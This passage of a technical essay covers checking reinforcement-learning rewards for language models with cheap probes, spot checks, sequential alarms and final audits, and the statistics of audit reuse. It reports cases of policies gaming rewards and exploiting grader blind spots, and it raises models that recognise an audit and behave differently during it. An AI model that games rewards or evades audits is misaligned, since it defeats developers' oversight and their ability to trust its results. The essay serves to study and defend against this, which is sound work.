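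Other work is more optimistic about uncorrected rewards. In *MemReward* (2026), a small frozen network predicted the rewards for 80 percent of questions, and the results were close to those from using true rewards on every question. But the study covers random prediction errors, not ones a policy could learn to exploit. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training with rubrics tolerates many grading errors. It judges the trained policies with a stronger grader, so a fault that both graders miss wouldn't show up. Wang planted a flaw that was easy to find and worth half the reward, which is probably harsher than most real cases. A developer can't easily tell in advance which situation applies.

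### Using both signals on every output

When a verifier takes little compute but is crude, developers can run it on every answer and use a learned score to add detail. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues did this for mathematics in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025). A rule-based checker set the range for each answer's reward, and a reward model placed the answer within that range. With a half-width of 0.1, for example, answers that fail the check earn between −0.1 and 0.1, and answers that pass earn between 0.9 and 1.1, so an answer that fails can't score higher than one that passes, however attractive its reasoning.

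On problems whose answers are hard to check by rule, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 66.3 when trained with this mixture, 57.1 with the checker alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. Simply blending the checker's and reward model's scores often made training unstable. Kwok and colleagues limited the influence of their learned score more simply, by adding it to the correctness reward with a weight of 0.1.

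Adding a learned score to the checker's reward is most useful when every answer in a group fails, because the checker alone then gives no signal. But these groups are also the least protected against errors in the learned score, because it alone determines their advantages, however narrow its range. For example, if four failed answers receive rewards of 0.1, 0, 0 and −0.1, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns these into advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

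### A schedule of spot checks

Take the earlier run of 100,000 rollouts, with a verifier that costs $0.50 per check and thresholds of 0.25 and 0.95. Suppose 50 percent of rollouts score above the upper threshold, 30 percent fall in the middle and 20 percent score below the lower one. A reasonable schedule is:

- Check every rollout in the middle, which takes 30,000 checks.
- Check a random 5 percent of the accepted rollouts, which takes 2,500.
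- Check a random 1 percent of the rejected rollouts, which takes 200.

This costs $16,350, compared with $50,000 for checking everything. The spot checks of accepted rollouts cost only $1,250. A developer who can't afford the rest could check a random share of the middle rollouts and correct the reward for the sampling.

The schedule needs a rule for when to stop training. If the score is calibrated at the start, fewer than 5 percent of the rollouts scoring above 0.95 are wrong. A developer who wants an alarm if that share reaches 15 percent can divide the run into ten blocks of 10,000 rollouts and start each block with a running total of 1. After each spot check of an accepted rollout, the developer multiplies the total by 3 (15/5) if the rollout is wrong and by 0.895 (85/95) if it is right. Training stops if the total passes 200.

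Five wrong results in a row at the start of a block are enough to stop the run, since 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 is 243, which is above 200. As long as no more than 5 percent of accepted rollouts are wrong, the total doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it passes 200 within a block to at most 1 in 200, so the chance of a false alarm over ten blocks is at most 5 percent. This holds even though the policy keeps changing and the developer looks at the total after every check. Repeating an ordinary significance test that often would produce many more false alarms.

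The number of checks needed depends mostly on the size of the rise. The table gives approximate figures for a single test at a time fixed in advance, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 90 percent chance of detection, and for the running total with its factors set for each rise:

| Share of accepted rollouts that are wrong | Checks for a single test | Average checks for the running total |
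| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% rises to 7% | 1,180 | 1,450 |
| 5% rises to 10% | 220 | 270 |
| 5% rises to 15% | 67 | 80 |
| 5% rises to 25% | 21 | 27 |

Each block has about 250 spot checks of accepted rollouts. That is plenty to detect a ten-point rise, borderline for five points and far too few for two. If the trouble starts in the middle of a block, the total may already have fallen well below 1, and the alarm may not sound until the next block. Spreading the same checks over all rollouts would slow detection, because only half of them would fall on accepted rollouts.

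Developers can also act on individual cases during training. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), developers regularly audited an agent's rollouts for gaming during a large training run. They used the findings to repair the training environments, and a grader set the reward of confirmed cases to zero before the advantages were calculated. Confirmed gaming stayed below 2 percent of rollouts, though this figure excludes any gaming the grader missed.

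After an alarm, the developer has to find out when the problem began so they can restart from a version saved before then. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against looking only at the latest high-scoring outputs. A shortcut may be everywhere by then, so it is easy to see, but those outputs don't show when it emerged. In the successful cases, an auditing agent looked broadly across the run, picked out a suspicious pattern, found one point before the pattern emerged and one after, and narrowed the gap between them. With 64 saved versions, halving the gap each time takes six comparisons.

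Restarting with the same probe would probably lead to the same failure, so the developer should first label some of the outputs that the probe scored wrongly and refit it with those labels. Because the developer also uses the spot checks to help choose which version of the model to keep, evaluating the finished model requires new spot checks.

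## What can one expensive audit at the end establish?

A final audit is an expensive evaluation of the finished model whose result never served as a reward during training. It comes after the spot checks and estimates how good the chosen model is. How much it can establish depends on what it measures, how many outputs it covers and how often the developers have used it before.

### Measuring the right thing independently

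The audit should measure the desired quality directly, on new outputs, with a method that was not used to produce the reward. It should also test the model in the form that people will use. Prasad and colleagues' system reduced false claims far more with its probes attached than without them, so an audit of one version would not hold for the other.

Wolf and colleagues met these conditions fairly well when they evaluated PROPEL's task generator. After training, they sampled new tasks from it and ran the solver on each one instead of using the probe's score. For software engineering, they also used 46 repositories to fit the probe, 11 others to train the generator and another 11 for the final evaluation. The same solver had supplied the probe's labels, but that does no harm here, because a useful task is defined as one that this solver sometimes solves. That definition is still a proxy, since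 practice tasks are supposed to make a solver better. A more demanding audit would train a solver on the tasks and measure the improvement.

The hallucination project had a less independent audit, because Gemini graded the finished policy with the same prompts and tools that had produced the probes' labels. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that most of the labels therefore agree by construction. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of false claim, the probes learn to accept it too, training can make such claims more common, and Gemini then grades them as true in the evaluation.

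Suppose a model makes 20 false claims per answer and the grader detects 15 of them. Training removes 9 of those 15 but adds 3 that the grader misses. The grader's count falls by 60 percent, from 15 to 6, while the true number falls by 30 percent, from 20 to 14.

Prasad and colleagues also checked labels by hand, which makes an error of this size less likely. Their other tests are only partial checks. Gemini was again the grader in a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, and it rated the trained policy's answer better 50.9 percent of the time, which is within sampling error of an even split. Standard benchmarks have their own answer keys but don't measure false claims in long answers. A more independent audit would give a few hundred random claims to human fact-checkers who couldn't see Gemini's verdicts. Using another model as the grader would probably help less, since Wong and colleagues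 found that outputs that caused errors in one grader also made three others less accurate.

### What a clean sample shows

If a model fails on a share p of its outputs, the chance that n random outputs contain no failure is

(1 − p)^n

With p at 1 percent and n at 300, this is 0.049. So if 300 random outputs contain no failures, the developers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. A quick rule for clean samples is to divide 3 by the number of outputs. The limits rise if the audit finds failures:

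| Outputs audited | Limit with no failures | Limit with 1 failure | Limit with 3 failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.77% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.26% |

At $50 per check, showing that the rate is below 1 percent costs at least $15,000, and showing that it is below 0.1 percent costs at least $150,000.

The limits also assume that the audit detects every failure in the sample. If it detects only 80 percent of them, a clean sample of 300 supports a limit of about 1.25 percent. If it can't detect a certain kind of failure at all, a clean sample of any size provides no evidence about how often that kind occurs.

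### Did training improve the model?

Comparing two models can take hundreds of graded examples. On the 11 new repositories, Wolf and colleagues reported that the share of useful bugs rose from 9.8 to 19.6 percent. The evaluation had 50 attempts per repository, or 550 in all, but the percentages cover only valid bugs on which at least two solver trials finished. Of these, 6 of 61 were useful before training and 29 of 148 after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain runs from about −0.1 to +19.6 points, which just includes zero. An audit needs about 200 graded bugs from each generator to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

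The result is clearer when all attempts are counted. Assuming each generator made 550 attempts, useful bugs rose from 1.1 to 5.3 percent of attempts, with an interval for the gain of about 2 to 6 percentage points. Much of this gain came from producing more bugs that the solver could be tested on, rather than bugs of more suitable difficulty.

Both intervals treat the bugs as independent, but bugs from the same repository are likely to resemble each other. Across all the repositories in the project, the share of attempts that produced a gradable bug ranged from 0 to 91 percent. If results within a repository have a correlation of 0.1, then 148 bugs spread evenly over 11 repositories carry about as much information as 66 independent ones. Adding repositories would help more than adding bugs from the same 11.

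Missing results can also distort the figures. About a quarter of the solver trials on the original generator's bugs in these repositories gave no result, for example because the solver ran out of time. If the solver runs out of time more often on hard bugs, leaving out those trials makes the generator's bugs look easier than they are.

The software engineering result also comes from a single training run, which is enough to judge the generator it produced but not to predict how a second run would turn out. The code puzzle results are better evidence for the method. Over three runs, the share of useful tasks roughly doubled on average, and the final share had a standard error of 0.6 points.

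### Rare and triggered faults

Random samples often miss rare faults. If a model fails once in 1,000 outputs, an audit of 300 outputs has a 26 percent chance of including a failure. A million outputs in ordinary use would include about 1,000 failures.

Some faults appear only in certain situations. Suppose a model invents figures in one in ten currency conversions, and 2 percent of prompts ask for a conversion. The overall failure rate is 0.2 percent, and a random audit of 300 outputs misses the fault 55 percent of the time. If the auditors suspect this category and check 100 conversions, they will almost certainly find the fault.

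A clean result from targeted checks covers only the triggers the auditors thought of. Auditors can combine both kinds of check, but to estimate the overall failure rate they have to weight each category by its share of normal use. Neither kind protects against a model that recognises the audit and behaves differently during it.

### Reusing the same audit

These confidence limits assume that the developers chose the model before seeing any audit results. Hoeffding's inequality shows how the uncertainty grows when they use the audit to choose. If each of n independent outputs gets a score between 0 and 1, the chance that the audited average is wrong by more than τ is at most

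2 × e^(−2nτ²)

For 550 outputs and 95 percent confidence, the margin τ is 5.8 points. If the developers audit 20 saved versions and keep the best, they must split the 5 percent chance of error evenly across the 20 results, which widens the margin to 7.8 points. Both margins are cautious because they hold for any success rate. Picking the best result also favours lucky ones. If all 20 versions really succeed 80 percent of the time and their sampling errors are independent, the best one will score about 83 percent on average.

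Reuse is more dangerous when the results of one test influence what the developers try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that the sample needed to answer m questions fixed in advance grows only with log m. In their experiment with adaptive reuse, a simulated analyst had 10,000 examples for training and another 10,000 held back for testing. The labels were random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 percent. The analyst selected attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63 percent on the held-back examples, although the Hoeffding margin for one classifier fixed in advance is only 1.4 points. Each selected attribute correlated slightly with the held-back labels by chance, and the classifier's score reflected the combined effect of 500 such correlations.

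Dwork and colleagues' remedy puts a program between the analyst and the held-back data. If the training and held-back scores differ by less than a set threshold, the program returns only the training score. Otherwise it returns the held-back score with random noise added, which it can do only a fixed number of times. In the same experiment, with the threshold set at about 4 points, the analyst no longer overfitted the held-back data.

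A simpler precaution is to tell the developers only whether each model passed. If they stop at the first pass, every earlier answer was "fail", so they can't use the answers to choose between models. Ten attempts then need the same margin as ten models fixed in advance, which is 7.4 points for 550 outputs. This protection is lost if the auditors hand over the failed outputs, because the developers can then fix those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

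### Restarting after a failed audit

Suppose half of all training runs produce a bad model, and the audit passes 10 percent of bad models and 95 percent of good ones. (An audit of 132 outputs that allows up to three failures has roughly these pass rates if bad models fail on 5 percent of outputs and good ones on 1 percent.) Out of 1,000 runs, 50 bad models and 475 good ones pass, so 9.5 percent of the passing models are bad. If the developers discard each model that fails and start an independent run until one passes, the chance that the passing model is bad is still 9.5 percent, however many runs they need (1.9 on average).

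*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, uses this kind of calculation to argue against training on a test for misalignment, which is when a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. In its example, only 10 percent of models are aligned, and the test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones. If the developers use the test only at the end, a model that passes has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. If they penalise failure during training, the chance will probably stay near 10 percent, according to the post, because a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass.

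The post compares this to giving a prize to someone who speaks French. If you ask strangers to translate a phrase, most of those who succeed will speak French, but if you announce the phrase and the prize in advance, anyone can look it up. The 50 percent figure follows from Bayes' rule, while the 10 percent figure is a judgement about how training would behave. Yeung and Ramaswamy's puzzle runs fit that judgement, since their probe was good at choosing between answers but stopped being useful once they trained on it.

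Restarts are rarely independent in practice. A reply to the post notes that training ideas probably tend to succeed or fail together. A longer response, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, adds that each failure should lower the developers' estimate of their whole approach. Suppose a training recipe is equally likely to be sound, with 90 percent of its runs good, or unsound, with 10 percent good. Half of all runs are still good on average, but a pass means less after each failure:

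| Failed runs before the first pass | Chance that the passing model is bad |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 3 | 48% |

The longer response therefore recommends using failures to find and drop bad recipes instead of rerunning the same one. Restarts also cost money. Even if the runs are independent, a developer who can afford only three has an 11 percent chance that all three fail.

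A larger audit would help if bad models pass by chance. Auditing 300 outputs and allowing six failures would pass about 97 percent of the good models in the example and less than 1 percent of the bad ones. It would not help if bad models pass because the audit can't detect their faults. The developers would then need a second audit that can detect faults the first one misses. If the second audit independently passes 10 percent of bad models and 95 percent of good ones, 1.1 percent of the models that pass both audits are bad. If it instead passes half of the bad models that passed the first audit, 5.2 percent are bad.

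### Training on the audit

Once developers include the audit's result in the reward, it is no longer a final audit, and its pass rates change. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* analyses the effect with Bayes' rule:

odds that a passing model is good = (share of good models / share of bad models) × (pass rate of good models / pass rate of bad models)

Training on the audit tends to make bad models more likely to pass, which lowers the second ratio. It may also produce more good models, which raises the first. In these invented cases, the audit always passes 95 percent of good models:

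| Use of the audit | Good models | Bad models that pass | All models that pass | Bad models among those that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only at the end | 50% | 10% | 52.5% | 9.5% |
| In training, with no more good models | 50% | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| In training, with somewhat more good models | 70% | 80% | 90.5% | 27% |
| In training, with many more good models | 90% | 80% | 93.5% | 8.6% |

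Training on a test can therefore give better odds of a good model even when it makes the test nearly useless. The response suggests this could happen if the test steers a model towards good behaviour early in training, before its values become hard to change. It also points out that a developer who can afford only one run can't restart, so raising the share of good models matters more.

The developers couldn't tell which of the last three rows applied to them, because more than 90 percent of models pass in each. They would need another audit that training had not affected. This favours training on one measure of quality and holding a different one back, as long as the two don't miss the same problems.

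### Stretching the audit with cheap scores

A developer who can run 300 verifier checks can usually collect thousands of scores from a grader or probe, but those scores can be misleading on their own. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, showed that a grader can rank models backwards. Suppose a grader's own answers are right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, for a total of 85, while model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, for a total of 95. Scored against the grader's answers, A gets 95 and B gets 85, because correct answers to the 20 questions the grader missed are marked wrong.

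Prediction-powered inference uses the audited outputs to correct this kind of error, much as random checks can correct a reward during training. If g is the cheap score and Y is the verifier's result, then

estimate = average of g on N unaudited outputs + average of (Y − g) on n audited outputs

Suppose a grader accepts 82 percent of 10,000 unaudited outputs. On 300 audited outputs, the grader accepts 83 percent and the verifier accepts 81 percent. Subtracting this 2-point difference from 82 percent gives an estimated success rate of 80 percent. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to compute valid confidence intervals for such estimates without any assumptions about the model that supplies the predictions, here the grader. More accurate predictions make the intervals narrower. The audited outputs must be a random sample of the outputs that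 the developers want to evaluate.

The variance of the estimate is

(variance of g) / N + (variance of Y − g) / n

Having many proxy scores makes the first term small but doesn't change the second. If the proxy scores correlate poorly with the verifier, the estimate can even be less precise than one based on the 300 checks alone. A refined version of the method avoids this by giving the proxy scores less weight when the correlation is weak.

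Dorner and colleagues calculated the most that this can save. If ρ is the correlation between the cheap score and the verifier's result, then even unlimited cheap scores can multiply the effective number of audited outputs by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the model is right 80 percent of the time, and the grader accepts 95 percent of right outputs and 30 percent of wrong ones. The grader agrees with the verifier on 90 percent of outputs, but the squared correlation between their verdicts, ρ², is only 0.46. Grader scores can therefore increase the effective sample size by a factor of at most about 1.8. With 10,000 grader scores, the 300 audited outputs would give as precise an estimate as about 540 would without the scores, and the margin of error would shrink from 4.5 to 3.4 percentage points.

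Dorner and colleagues also proved that the gain can't exceed a factor of two if the grader agrees with the verifier no more often than the model is right. For example, a model might be right on 90 of 100 outputs, and the grader might agree with the verifier on 90. Even if the grader catches all ten failures, it also rejects ten good outputs. Half of its rejections are then wrong, and the gain is at most a factor of 1.8. With yes-or-no scores, the factor-of-two limit applies to every unbiased method that combines the grader's scores with a random sample of verifier results.

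In the paper's experiments on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the gain with yes-or-no scores passed two only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the grader's probabilities helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the grader, the gain was slightly above two for a model that was 5 percent less accurate, but below two for the stronger Claude 3.5. Larger gains are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. If the grader makes only a fifth as many mistakes as the model, the limit on the gain rises to ten.

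A probe that served as the training reward is a poor choice for improving the audit's estimate. After training, right and wrong answers alike can get high scores, as in Yeung and Ramaswamy's puzzle runs, so the scores help little. A weak probe adds little even without this problem. If 20 percent of tasks are useful and a probe classifies 65 percent of each class correctly, roughly as PROPEL's did before training, its scores can increase the audit's effective sample size by a factor of at most 1.06.

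*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes another approach and builds the grader's recall (t) and false positive rate (f) into the estimate. In its simplest form, the idea gives

success rate = (share accepted − f) / (t − f)

For the grader in the example, this is (0.82 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or 80 percent. The developers have to measure both rates on the finished model's outputs. If they measured them before training and f has since risen from 0.30 to 0.60, the formula with the old rates still gives 80 percent, but the true success rate is 63 percent.

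### What a failed audit leaves open

Outputs that fail the audit can show what kind of fault a model has. In Wolf and colleagues' evaluation on new repositories, most of the trained generator's bugs were too hard for the solver, so a further run should aim for easier ones. These results don't show when the problem began, or whether it came from the probe, its labels or the training settings. To find out, the developers need saved versions of the model from earlier in the run, or new runs with one part changed. If they use the failed outputs to guide the repair, they also need new audit data for the repaired model.

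An audit at the end also comes too late to save the cost of the run. In the earlier example of 100,000 rollouts, the developers spend $25,500 before a $500 audit can reveal a failure. If they go back to an earlier saved version, they need to audit that version too.
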